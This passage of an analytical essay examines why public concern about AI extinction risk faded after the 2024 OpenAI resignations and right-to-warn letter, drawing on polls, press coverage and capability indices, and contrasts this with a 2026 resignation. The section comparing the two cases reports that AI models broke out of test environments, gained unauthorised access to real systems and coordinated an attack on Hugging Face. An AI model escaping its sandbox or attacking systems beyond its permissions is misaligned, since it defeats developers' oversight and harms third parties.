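Axios published "Doomers have lost the AI fight" the week Sutskever left, almost three weeks before the letter. The article treated his departure as a defeat for people who feared AI, and hardly as a warning. Every competitor had adopted Altman's view that companies should release AI quickly and let society adapt. Elon Musk, an early doomer, was putting billions into his own AI company. The public had got used to the "limits and frustrations" of existing tools, which made the doomers' scenarios look far-fetched.

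The first part of Axios's verdict is well supported, because the companies' releases and the departures were public. Axios cited no poll for its claim about the public. YouGov did find less concern about extinction by March 2024, but a year earlier it had found that frequent users of AI tools were more concerned than people who never used them. Axios also conceded that disaster "could still happen". It said that companies had sidelined critics of bias and misinformation even though those dangers had grown, so losing influence in Silicon Valley did not show that critics had been wrong.

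YouGov asked about extinction in March 2024 and not again until the end of November, so the resignations' effect on public concern is hard to measure. Concern was slightly lower in the second poll, which makes a large, lasting rise unlikely, but it could have jumped in June and fallen back by autumn without showing up in either poll.

### Procedural requests

One explanation is that the letter asked for the wrong thing. Its four requests were not specific to AI and would have applied equally well to employees of a chemical plant. Readers learned that insiders wanted permission to warn the public, but not much about what they would say. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, published the same day, complained that such letters had "surprisingly little to say about what safe development might actually look like in practice".

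The letter's text supports this description, but the description doesn't explain the public's reaction. The 2023 extinction statement asked for nothing and was still the lead story in newspapers. Some of the letter's signatories also named dangers and remedies later. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), Saunders told the Senate that OpenAI's newest model could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat. He also testified that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen GPT-4. He thought it plausible that someone could build AGI in as little as three years, and he wanted independent testing before and after release.

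In *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024), Toner asked senators for mandatory transparency, outside audits and clearer liability. She said outsiders often treated AGI as "a science-fiction pipe dream or a marketing ploy" while engineers at the leading companies considered it an entirely serious goal. She and Saunders both asked for whistleblower protection.

By September, insiders had provided the details that the letter lacked, yet YouGov still found no rise in concern ten weeks later. This is an imperfect test of whether details would raise concern, since far fewer people follow a subcommittee hearing than read about dissent at OpenAI.

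### What employees could say

The signatories said "broad confidentiality agreements" prevented them from disclosing more, and Platformer thought this might be why the charges seemed thin. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, made just one specific complaint in the *New York Times* article about the letter. He said some employees believed that Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied.

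The agreements included two kinds of clause, and OpenAI had already relaxed one of them. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism, while a non-disclosure clause forbids revealing internal information, whether or not it is critical. On 23 May, twelve days before the letter, OpenAI confirmed that it was releasing most former employees from their non-disparagement clauses, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). By June, most former employees could therefore criticise OpenAI, but they still couldn't publish its confidential information. Current employees also risked losing their jobs if they spoke out.

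It is less clear that the secrets would have alarmed anyone. A few came out anyway. On 12 July the *Washington Post* quoted employees who said that OpenAI had "squeezed" safety testing of its new model, GPT-4o, to meet a May launch date. This was more specific than anything in the letter, but it had no visible effect on the polls. Jacob Coxon's warning two years later reached far more people, though it contained almost no inside information beyond what his colleagues believed.

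### Contracts, Altman and a film star's voice

The dispute about contracts was also a good news story, with secret documents, executives' signatures and an apology. Reporters could check its facts, which they couldn't do with a prediction about AGI. It broke in the same few days as Scarlett Johansson's allegation that OpenAI had copied her voice for its newly demonstrated voice assistant after she declined to work with the company. On 20 May OpenAI announced that it was withdrawing the voice, NBC Los Angeles reported. Two days later, Altman and other executives faced questions about the contracts at a staff meeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024).

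By then Fortune (2024) was describing Altman's "laundry list of PR problems", which included the dispute with Scarlett Johansson, the treatment of former employees, and the computing power that the Superalignment team never got. The team's job had been to keep people in control of superhuman AI, but Fortune presented its fate as another public relations problem for the chief executive.

Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Altman on 1 August and cited the report of rushed safety tests. But Grassley (2024) asked only whether OpenAI had changed its agreements, how many employees had asked to disclose information to federal authorities, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced. He didn't ask whether the tests had been adequate or the model was dangerous. He had campaigned against restrictive contracts for over a decade, so they were the part of the story he knew how to pursue.

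I find this explanation better supported than the two before it, because what reporters and a senator wrote shows the change of subject. But we don't know how the coverage would have gone without the contracts. Reporters might have written more about losing control of AI, or they might have lost interest in the employees who left after a week. The contracts may even have kept those employees in the news. It would help to count how many articles about them in May and June 2024 mentioned extinction or loss of control, and to compare that with coverage of Hinton's resignation.

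Other news certainly also competed with the departing employees for attention. The Hill's *Former Google, OpenAI employees testify before Senate on AI regulation* introduced the September 2024 hearing with the danger of election deepfakes and noted that the vote was 49 days away. But the warnings of September 2026 made headlines shortly before midterm elections, though midterms take up less space in the news than a presidential race.

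### No incident to point to

In June 2024 nobody could point to an AI system that had escaped its developers' control and done serious damage. Platformer was sympathetic to the signatories but found the safety argument "a bit tedious", since the harms from language models so far had been "funnier than they have been terrifying". OpenAI had just published its first account of covert influence operations that used its products, and it contained little to report. This is one journalist's opinion, but it is useful because the journalist was deciding that day what to write about the letter.

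The 2023 surge showed that a warning about AI can make news without an incident, but many people were hearing the warning for the first time that year. An incident may matter more once the warning is familiar, because it gives editors something new to print.

### The comparison with Jacob Coxon in 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, were "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". By the next night he had appeared on CNN, and Hinton on the BBC's *Newsnight*. *Prospect* noted that the claims were "nothing new". According to *Fortune* (2026), more senior people had given much the same warning at least four times since 2023.

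| | OpenAI leavers, 2024 | Coxon, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-known charge | Products came before safety | AI could kill everyone by 2030 |
| Incidents | None comparable | AI models had broken out of tests and into real computer systems |
| Colleagues | All four current OpenAI staff who signed the letter were anonymous | Six current staff of AI companies agreed by name within 72 hours |
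| Company heads | Altman was sad to see Leike go and said OpenAI had more to do | Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slower pace, and Musk agreed |
| Views of the resignation post | 6.1 million, for Leike | Over 100 million |

Coxon's post had at least sixteen times as many views as Leike's. Views count appearances on a screen, not people, but a gap that size is hard to dismiss. Fortune calls the two posts "nearly identical", but I think that is wrong. In his most quoted line, Leike accused OpenAI of bad priorities, while Coxon told readers that they might die. The wording alone could explain some of the gap in views.

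The incidents had happened that summer. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had left test environments and gained unauthorised access to real systems. OpenAI's models had coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) linked the heightened talk of danger to these episodes. In the thread translated in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, Coxon called the attack a warning shot that had made it more feasible for American laboratories to agree on a pace.

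Support from colleagues was also new. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. The warning then became "vastly more explosive", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Open Magazine's *'AI could kill us all'* notes that Hubinger's figure was a personal estimate and that he considered the risk from current models low. Zeteo collected similar statements from five other people then working at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. In 2024, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only signatory of the right-to-warn letter who gave both his name and a current job at an AI company.

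Amodei's essay came out four days after the post, according to The Irish Times, and Musk responded "Dario is right". By then the post had already passed 100 million views, so the essay can't have caused the warning's initial spread, but it may have helped keep the subject in the news.

The incidents have the opposite problem, because people had known about them for weeks before Coxon resigned. Newsit's Greek profile *Τζέικομπ Κόξον* suggests that he drew public attention to a series of developments that had not attracted it individually. If so, the public needed someone to explain what the incidents meant, and would not have believed Coxon without them.

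Investors also had a new reason to care, because both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's valuation could approach $2 trillion. AI was far more capable than it had been in the spring of 2024, and the public was already somewhat more worried about extinction.

Ben Goertzel, a veteran AGI researcher, gives a more hostile explanation in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He argues that Coxon was a long-standing doomer whose network orchestrated a media campaign. Coxon says he decided alone and then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice, and the Greek profile confirms that such people helped to spread his post. But the 2024 letter was organised too, with its own website, a press address, three famous endorsers and a *New York Times* article on the day it came out. Good organisation could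 have helped Coxon, but it doesn't distinguish the two cases very well.

Two cases can't show which of these differences mattered. Even if we consider only incidents, agreement from colleagues and agreement from company heads, each can be present or absent, which makes eight combinations. A full explanation would cover whether a resignation dominates the news under each one. All three were absent in 2024 and present in 2026, so the other six combinations are untested, and 2⁶ = 64 explanations fit both cases. If we assume that none of the three could ever reduce attention, 18 still fit. For example, an incident may be enough by itself, or a warning may need both an incident and colleagues who confirm it.

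Those three differences are not a full explanation, because Hinton's resignation in 2023 made news around the world before any AI agents had attacked a company and before the heads of the leading laboratories were calling for a slower pace. His fame must have helped, and so must the novelty of the warning. Leike had neither advantage, and Coxon, who was almost unknown, had only the three differences in his favour.

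Another case with only some of these conditions would help. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* describes one candidate, a safety researcher who left Anthropic earlier in 2026 to pursue poetry and warned that the world was in danger. His departure drew far less attention. That suggests a resignation from a leading laboratory was not enough even in 2026, though his warning may also have been vaguer. Hourly view counts for Coxon's post would be better evidence. Colleagues probably mattered a good deal if views jumped after Hubinger's reply, but probably not if the post was already spreading just as fast.

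### What the 2024 episode changed

OpenAI conceded much of what the departing employees wanted on contracts before the letter appeared. Kokotajlo had refused to sign the exit agreement and had told Vox about it. In the 23 May memo, described by NBC Los Angeles, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, whether or not they had signed. It also promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from existing ones, unless the clause was mutual. After the letter, OpenAI could also cite an anonymous hotline for employees' concerns.

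Legislation took longer. The signatories had argued that ordinary whistleblower protections cover reports of illegal activity, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Grassley introduced a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers in May 2025. That September, California enacted SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models. It bars developers of these models from punishing employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities. The largest developers must also give those employees an anonymous internal channel. It is uncertain how much the 2024 letter contributed, but the law meets part of the letter's second request. It doesn't meet the fourth, because it protects reports to officials and managers but not disclosures to the press.

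## Predictions, products and the belief that AI progress had stalled

When the people who left OpenAI in 2024 gave their warnings, the public had been using ChatGPT for a year and a half. AI had not taken over anything in that time, and some of the most visible AI products were making silly mistakes. People could reasonably have concluded that the predictions of 2023 had failed, or that the technology had stopped improving and no longer needed watching. Whether the predictions had failed depends on what people had predicted and by when, and whether the technology had stopped improving depends on how well new models did in tests.

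### What the 2023 warnings predicted, and by when

A prediction fails if its deadline passes and nothing has happened, so one without a deadline can't fail that way. Neither can a conditional prediction until somebody builds the kind of AI it is about.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt's review of 2024 for Techdirt quoted no prediction of disaster for that year, although she wanted to show that the doomers had gone too far in 2023 and had reason to quote one if she knew of it. Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, spoke of a planet without humans in the "not-too-distant future". Dan Hendrycks put the probability of doom at 80 percent. Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction that "an actually smarter and uncaring entity" would kill us depended on someone building one. Connor Leahy, head of the AI start-up Conjecture, came closest to giving a date. He did not expect people to survive the century, and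 added, "I'm not even sure we'll get out of this decade!"

Other well-known people were more specific. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton guessed that AI would become more intelligent than people in 5 to 20 years. In June Matt Clifford, an adviser to the British prime minister, told a television interviewer that within about two years AI could be powerful enough to threaten many lives. In July Dario Amodei of Anthropic told a Senate subcommittee that in two or three years AI might let many more people carry out large-scale biological attacks.

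| Warning | Kind | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement | Undated | – |
| Tegmark: no humans left | Undated | – |
| Hendrycks: 80 percent probability of doom | Undated | – |
| Yudkowsky: a smarter, uncaring AI kills us | Conditional | – |
| Clifford: AI could threaten many lives | Dated | June 2025 |
| Amodei: AI could make biological attacks easier | Dated | July 2026 |
| Leahy: people may not survive the decade | Dated | End of 2029 |
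| Hinton: AI more intelligent than people | Dated | May 2043 at the latest |

None of the warnings in the table had a deadline in 2024. Clifford and Amodei are the best counterexamples to the idea that the warnings were vague, but their deadlines were later. They also described what AI could make possible, so the absence of an attack would not strictly prove them wrong. Given how much people said about AI in 2023, somebody may well have predicted extinction for 2024, but the prominent warnings for that year were about deepfakes in elections.

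One Techdirt reader nevertheless recalled predictions "throughout 2023" that AI would make humanity extinct in 2024, and expected the doomers to move the date to 2025 or 2026. He gave no example of such a prediction. Another reader said it was a strawman to pretend that people had feared disaster within twelve months, and a third replied that Weiss-Blatt had never claimed they did. A few comments can't show how common the false memory was, but an alarming statement without a date could plausibly be remembered as a prediction for the following year.

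A quiet 2024 was also weak evidence against the gloomiest of these people. Suppose Leahy's remark meant an even chance of catastrophe between the start of 2024 and the end of 2029, with the same risk each year. The chance of getting through any one year is then 0.5^(1/6), or about 89 percent. Someone who began 2024 undecided between that forecast and no risk at all should, after a year without catastrophe, believe the forecast with probability

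0.5 × 0.89 / (0.5 × 0.89 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.47

which is a fall of only three points, from 50 to 47 percent. The fall would be smaller still if the risk grows as AI improves, because less of it would then belong to 2024. "Failed predictions" was therefore more an impression than a record.

### Limits on computing power as implied predictions

Weiss-Blatt had a better argument about proposals to restrict AI models by the computing power used to train them. This is measured in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations. According to Techdirt, the Center for AI Safety had proposed banning open-source models above 10²³ FLOP, a limit that Meta's Llama 2 exceeded. Leahy suggested a cap of 10²⁴ on all models, and the Future of Life Institute wanted strict rules above 10²⁵. Weiss-Blatt thought each proposal amounted to a claim that larger models would bring doom. The venture capitalist Krishnan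 Rohit complained that the danger line was "always just a bit higher than where we are today".

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. That is about 20 times Leahy's cap and twice the institute's limit. GPT-4 was released in March 2023 and did not cause a catastrophe.

A compute limit is a precaution, like a speed limit, and most drivers who exceed a speed limit don't crash. The Future of Life Institute noted that its rules would apply to fewer than ten existing systems, so it can't have thought that every model above the limit would cause a catastrophe. Weiss-Blatt's examples do count against the strictest proposals, because people used Llama 2 and GPT-4 for a year or more without the mass harm that would have justified a ban. Voters who had heard of the proposals could reasonably have trusted their sponsors less,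 though probably few voters followed a debate about FLOP.

### Everyday errors and investors' doubts

Hype fatigue is the loss of interest that sets in when people keep hearing that a technology will change everything but don't see that in their own experience. It can make people discount warnings as much as promises, because both depend on the technology being powerful.

A memorable mismatch between predictions and products came in May 2024, when Google began showing AI-written answers, called AI Overviews, above its American search results. Within days users were sharing answers that recommended using glue to keep cheese on pizza or eating a small rock every day. The first came from an old joke on Reddit and the second from the satirical newspaper The Onion. Google then restricted the feature. The errors were weak evidence of what the best models could do, since they came from a fast system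 that summarised whatever the search engine found, but they appeared in a product used by far more people than read about AI research.

Some readers who commented on the Techdirt article thought AI posed little danger because its abilities were limited. One expected humanity to go extinct before anyone built an AI "as smart as a dog". Another wrote that language models can only make things up, and that AI would kill us only if powerful people used it for tasks it couldn't do. This second reader still expected it to "end in tears" if people relied on language models for medical or legal decisions. Silly errors can thus weaken fear of superhuman AI while adding to worry about ordinary AI, which may partly explain why Pew's measure of general concern stayed high in 2024.

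Investors had a different doubt, which was whether AI would earn enough to justify the spending on it. In June 2024 David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, estimated the revenue needed. He took the chip maker Nvidia's expected sales of about $150 billion a year and doubled them, because chips are about half the cost of a data centre. He then doubled the result to leave the companies using the chips a 50 percent gross margin. The answer was $600 billion a year, far more than AI companies were earning. In the same month a Goldman Sachs report, *Gen AI: Too Much Spend, Too Little Benefit?*, put the coming investment at about $1 trillion. Jim Covello, the bank's head of stock research, doubted that it would pay off, though other analysts in the report were more hopeful.

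In August the research firm Gartner said generative AI had passed the "peak of inflated expectations", where Gartner had placed it only a year earlier. In Gartner's hype cycle, a chart of the stages it thinks new technologies go through, the next stage is the "trough of disillusionment".

Cahn and Covello were asking whether AI would make money, and Gartner was describing expectations. None of their claims depended on the models having stopped improving. A technology can ruin its investors and still be dangerous, but someone who read only the headlines could easily have taken this as evidence that AI was a fad.

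Another explanation is that the public was too pleased with AI to worry, rather than too disappointed. OODA Loop's *Silicon Valley stifled the AI doom movement in 2024*, a short summary of another outlet's article, states that the industry drowned out the warnings by promoting a "practical and prosperous vision" of generative AI. The polls fit this explanation somewhat better than they fit disappointment. YouGov's respondents became more hopeful about AI during 2024, and more of them were using it.

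### The November 2024 reports about OpenAI's next model

Doubts about progress itself became prominent in November, when The Information published *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of ‘GPT’ AI Improvements Slows*, a report on Orion, the model OpenAI was preparing as a successor to GPT-4. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*, Orion improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. It was better with language but did not reliably beat GPT-4 at tasks such as programming.

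This mattered because developers had relied on scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves with its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. Training a model takes roughly

C = 6 × N × D

operations, where *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and *D* is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, that it learns from. A well-known 2022 paper, Chinchilla, found that the best use of four times as much computing power is to double both *N* and *D*. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* points out that the researchers had demonstrated this for models of up to 16 billion parameters and had not determined whether it would hold for larger ones.

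The rule also explains why data could become a problem. Doubling *D* takes twice as much text, and companies can order more chips more easily than they can find that much new text. The Information's sources said developers had already got most of what they could out of publicly available text, according to a passage quoted by Marketing AI Institute.

The anonymous accounts of Orion included some good news. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* reports that Orion had matched GPT-4 when only a quarter of its training was complete. People were disappointed by how little the remaining training was expected to add.

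The claim became broader as other writers covered the story. The Information's headline was about the rate of improvement in GPT models and a change of strategy at one company. The Decoder wrote that language model development seemed to have "hit a ceiling" and that the slowdown affected the whole industry. On 26 November, Sparks (2024) wrote in *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown*, on a Georgetown University law site, that an era of "explosive, exponential AI growth" might be ending. eWeek was still covering the story two days later in *OpenAI Orion Model Evaluation Setbacks Spark Industry Concerns* (2024).

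On 10 November an OpenAI employee, quoted by Marketing AI Institute, replied that scaling now had two dimensions. Companies could still train larger models for longer, but they could also let a model compute for longer before it answered. Models that work this way are known as reasoning models, and OpenAI had released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September. Sam Altman also replied a few days later, writing that "there is no wall".

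Both sides turned out to be partly right. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. According to Fortune (2025), Altman praised it as the first AI that felt like talking to a thoughtful person but warned that it was not a reasoning model and "won't crush benchmarks". OpenAI already had a reasoning model, o1, that scored higher.

### What later measurement shows

Epoch AI has since combined the results of many tests into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale is arbitrary, as Epoch AI explains, because it is defined by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. The scores are therefore useful only for comparing models.

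The next table combines scores from an Epoch AI analysis of September 2026 data with time horizons estimated by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person.

| Model | Released | Index score | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 126.2 | 5 minutes |
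| Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 126.5 | 6 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 130.0 | 19 minutes |
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.6 | – |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | 39 minutes |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | 137.6 | – |

Reports of a plateau spread during the fastest rise in the best score since GPT-4. The best score rose by 3.8 points in the 15.2 months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or 0.25 points a month. It then rose by 12.7 points in the 5.9 months from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1, or 2.1 points a month, more than eight times as fast. About half of this gain was already public when the Orion story broke, because o1-mini had been out for two months.

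The contrast is too large for imprecise scores to explain. Epoch's 90 percent interval for GPT-4, 120.8 to 130.1, puts the early rate between zero and 0.6 points a month, while the interval for o1 puts the later rate between 1.8 and 2.3. An older edition of the index, which scores GPT-4 at 125.8 and o1 at 142.3, gives almost the same rates.

However, starting and ending with record-breaking models exaggerates the difference. GPT-4 was a big jump, which a count starting at its release leaves out, and no model beat o1's record until the end of March 2025. Spreading the gain since Claude 3.5 Sonnet over the whole period up to then gives a rate of 1.4 points a month, still more than five times the earlier one.

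Epoch avoids choosing particular models by fitting a line with one bend to all the record scores from December 2021 to December 2025:

S(t) = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − t₀)

Here *S* is the best score, *b* is the yearly gain before the date *t₀*, and *b* + *c* is the yearly gain after it. Epoch tried 5,000 possible dates and kept the one that fitted best, 8 April 2024. The gain was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it. The 90 percent interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024.

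April may also be too early. The edition of the index behind that estimate gives Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, a score of 132.3 and a date in May 2024. In the newer edition, the May version scores only 127.2, and a version from that September scores 132.7. If the older edition combined the later version's score with the earlier version's date, it would have made the acceleration appear to start too early. Epoch's newer analysis separates reasoning models, which first appeared in September 2024, from the rest. The record rose by 14 points a year among reasoning models and by 6 points a year among the others. Whether the acceleration began in April or September, it had begun before the November reports.

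METR's time horizons show a milder acceleration. They grew by a factor of 3.5 from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, doubling every eight and a half months, and then doubled in the six months to o1. When Epoch launched the index, its rule of thumb was that five points matched about one doubling of the time horizon. By that rule, the horizon should have grown by a factor of 1.7 in the first period and 5.8 in the second, but it grew by 3.5 and 2.1. Total growth is roughly the same on both measures, and neither shows a stall in late 2024, but they differ on when the growth happened. METR's timing is uncertain too, because its interval for Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs from 9 to 34 minutes.

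*General capability*, an essay on measuring AI, compares the index to IQ, where a rise from 115 to 130 is not really the same amount of extra intelligence as a rise from 85 to 100. The size of each step depends on assumptions in the statistical model, so "eight times as fast" describes test scores and may not carry over to anything people care about. Nobody could have consulted the index in November 2024 either, because GPT-5, one of the two models that fix its scale, came out in August 2025. Journalists that autumn had only scattered test results and what company insiders told them.

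People could also have missed the acceleration because it happened largely in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and companies can easily train a model to get more of them right. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of the four measures it examined, and all three lean heavily on those subjects. The fourth, a set of programming tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no speed-up, although it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Someone who used a chatbot for emails and recipes in late 2024 might have noticed little change and reasonably thought that progress had slowed.

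The reports about Orion are fairly consistent with the index. In the older edition, an improved version of GPT-3 scored 104.6, GPT-4 scored 21 points higher, and GPT-4.5 scored 11 points higher than GPT-4. The second gain was about half the first, though the GPT-3 score is very imprecise. People were wrong to generalise from one way of improving models to AI as a whole.

### Whether the belief reached the public

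Most of the talk of a plateau appeared where investors and specialists would see it. The Information is a subscription publication for people in technology and business, and Sequoia and Goldman Sachs wrote mainly for investors. Far more people saw Google's search errors, but those didn't suggest that AI was getting worse or had stopped improving.

The belief that AI progress had stalled can't explain most of the fall in concern about extinction, which came before the search errors, the investors' reports and the Orion story. Concern fell only three more points between YouGov's March poll and its next one, taken about two and a half weeks after the Orion story, and that drop could be chance. If hearing about a plateau made a person ten percentage points less likely to be concerned, 30 percent of American adults would have had to hear about it and believe it to produce even those three points.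 That seems like a lot for a story about the training of an unreleased model.

GPT-4.5 seemed to confirm that AI progress had stalled, but a YouGov poll of Americans a week after its release found almost the same level of concern about extinction as in December. To test whether the two beliefs are linked, a poll would have to ask the same people how fast they think AI is improving and how worried they are about extinction.

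A real lull in 2023 fits the polls better than the rumoured one in 2024. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, and Epoch AI notes that no model since has led for a third as long. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus took it in February 2024, and the typical leader has lasted about seven weeks. So for most of the period when concern fell fastest, nobody released a model clearly better than GPT-4, which came out before the pause letter. That gave people time to get used to GPT-4 and left editors with no new record-breaking model to report.

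People's worry did not simply follow progress in the best models, though. YouGov recorded its lowest level of concern in December 2024, after half a year of rapid progress, and concern did not clearly recover until June 2025. The delay may have occurred because people react to progress only once it reaches products they use. But the lull also coincided with the ordinary decline of a news story, and the polls can't separate the two explanations.

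## How far AI safety became a party matter in the 2024 US campaign

Polls show that concern about AI fell somewhat among Republicans after their leaders took a side, but the change was too small and too late to explain most of the fade. In July 2024, four months before Donald Trump won the election, the Republican Party promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI. Republican voters might have concluded that AI safety was a Democratic cause and stopped worrying about it. A presidential campaign also reaches nearly everyone, whereas rumours of a plateau in AI reached mainly investors and specialists. But if partisanship had caused most of the fade, concern should have fallen mostly among Republicans, and mostly after their leaders took a side.

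### Near agreement in 2023

Democrats and Republicans held similar views on AI risk at the start of the period. In an August 2023 YouGov poll, 75 percent of Democrats and 78 percent of Republicans believed AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race, according to WIOD's *Poll*. Fewer people were concerned when YouGov asked a stricter question about AI ending the human race, but the gap was again small, with conservatives three points more concerned than liberals.

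Democrats and Republicans hardly differed over the danger of AI, and they also mostly agreed on what to do about it. Rethink Priorities (2023) polled 2,444 American adults on 14 April, about two weeks after the pause letter, and found that support for a pause did not vary with political identity. Democrats were slightly keener on an AI regulator modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. The New York Review of Books reported that in November the polling company Ipsos found more than 70 percent of Democrats and of Republicans in favour of standards for testing the safety of AI.

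### What the candidates said

In December 2023, about a month after Biden signed the executive order, Trump told supporters in Iowa that he would cancel it and ban the use of AI to censor Americans. The Republican platform of July 2024 also promised to cancel the order, calling it dangerous and saying it imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. The platform added that "Republicans support AI development rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing".

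The clause came right after a promise to end the Democrats' "Crypto crackdown", and an essay in The New York Review of Books that is hostile to Trump treats both as promises made in return for Silicon Valley's support. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz backed Trump that year. By their own account they are the world's biggest investors in cryptocurrency, and their firm has two AI funds worth billions. Horowitz said that Trump wrote the AI clause himself. The investors plainly had an interest in lighter rules, but that doesn't show that Trump included the clause in return for their support, since he had made the same promise about AI seven months earlier.

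A Republican who paid close attention would have heard that Biden's rules were bad and that the big companies had selfish reasons to want rules, but not that AI was safe. "Look, AI is very scary, but we absolutely have to win," Trump told Andreessen and Horowitz, because otherwise China would win. His running mate, JD Vance, had told a Senate hearing that July that he worried that rules urged by the large AI companies might benefit those companies more than consumers. Critics of the industry, few of them Republicans, had raised much the same concern in 2023 when they called the extinction statement self-serving. Elon Musk, who had signed the pause letter, became one of Trump's main supporters.

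Kamala Harris did not campaign on the risk of extinction from AI either. In a London speech as vice president in November 2023, she widened the word "existential" to cover harms that AI was already doing, such as an old man losing his health cover because of a faulty algorithm. In her only debate with Trump, in September 2024, she mentioned AI in a remark about winning the technological race with China. Both candidates talked about AI as a race to win. Their parties disagreed about Biden's AI order, but a voter could have followed that disagreement without hearing about loss of control.

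### How a warning becomes partisan

Most people have no settled opinion about how to regulate AI, but many have one about Biden and Trump. Without studying the subject, they can adopt the position of politicians they trust, which political scientists call cue-taking. The Republican clause tied AI rules to Biden and to an existing quarrel about free speech and left-wing bias, sometimes summed up as "woke AI". That one sentence let Republicans choose a side without reading the order.

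This would reduce concern about extinction only if voters went from seeing the safety rules as a Democratic project to seeing the danger itself as a Democratic exaggeration. A voter can believe the first without believing the second, just as someone can oppose a particular gun law and still worry about crime.

The explanation also works only if enough voters heard the cue, and AI seems to have been a small part of the campaign. The clause on AI was a single bullet point in the platform's third chapter. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) describes AI as an emerging issue in the 2026 midterm elections, and even that year only 6 percent of voters in The Argument's poll put it among their two most important issues. A count of 2024 advertisements that mentioned AI would give a better idea of how many people the message reached.

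Opinion on regulation is the most direct test, because the Republican clause was about regulation. In March 2024, YouGov found that 71 percent of Democrats and 68 percent of Republicans wanted more regulation of AI, while only 8 percent of Republicans wanted less. Among all Americans, support for more regulation was 67 percent in that poll, 68 percent just after the election and 71 percent in March 2025. This is a slight rise, whereas a 20-point fall in Republican support should have lowered the national figure by about six points, unless other voters had moved the opposite way.

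### Concern about extinction by party

YouGov's question about the end of the human race allows a rough comparison of left and right over time. The table compares liberals with conservatives where YouGov reported ideology, and Democrats with Republicans where it reported party.

| Date | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Liberals 42% | Conservatives 45% |
| March 2024 | Democrats 40% | Republicans 43% |
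| March 2025 | Democrats 38% | Republicans 35% |
| September 2026 | Liberals 61% | Conservatives 44% |

In mid-March 2024, three months after Trump's promise in Iowa, Republicans were still slightly more concerned than Democrats. The figure for independents was lower, at 35 percent, only because more of them were unsure. Among people who gave a definite answer, 47 percent of Democrats, 46 percent of independents and 48 percent of Republicans were concerned. National concern had already fallen by seven of the ten points it would eventually lose, and a party split can't have caused that drop because the parties had not split.

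The remaining three points are harder to judge. Between March 2024 and March 2025 concern fell by eight points among Republicans and two among Democrats, and rose by three among independents. Republicans made up about 31 percent of YouGov's weighted sample, so their change took

0.31 × 8 ≈ 2.5

points off the national figure, which fell by two points in all. On the face of it, then, Republicans account for the whole of the decline during that year. But only 311 Republicans took part in the first of these polls and about as many in the second. Allowing for weighting as before, the margin of error on their eight-point fall is about ten points, so it could be chance.

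A change in Republicans' answers is stronger evidence. The share of Republicans who were "not at all concerned" rose from 18 to 29 percent, with a margin of error of about nine points, while among Democrats it fell from 23 to 16 percent. This pattern would be expected if voters were taking cues from their parties, but it is one comparison among many and could still be due to chance.

The same arithmetic limits how much of the whole fade party politics could explain. For Republicans alone to lower national concern by ten points, concern among them would have had to fall about 32 points, from 45 percent to 13. A ten-point fall among Republicans would have been enough to produce the last three points of the national decline. That is plausible, since YouGov found Republican concern down eight points by March 2025, three months after the national low. The party figures from YouGov's poll of late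 November and early December 2024 would show whether Republican concern had already fallen by then.

### Worry about AI in daily life

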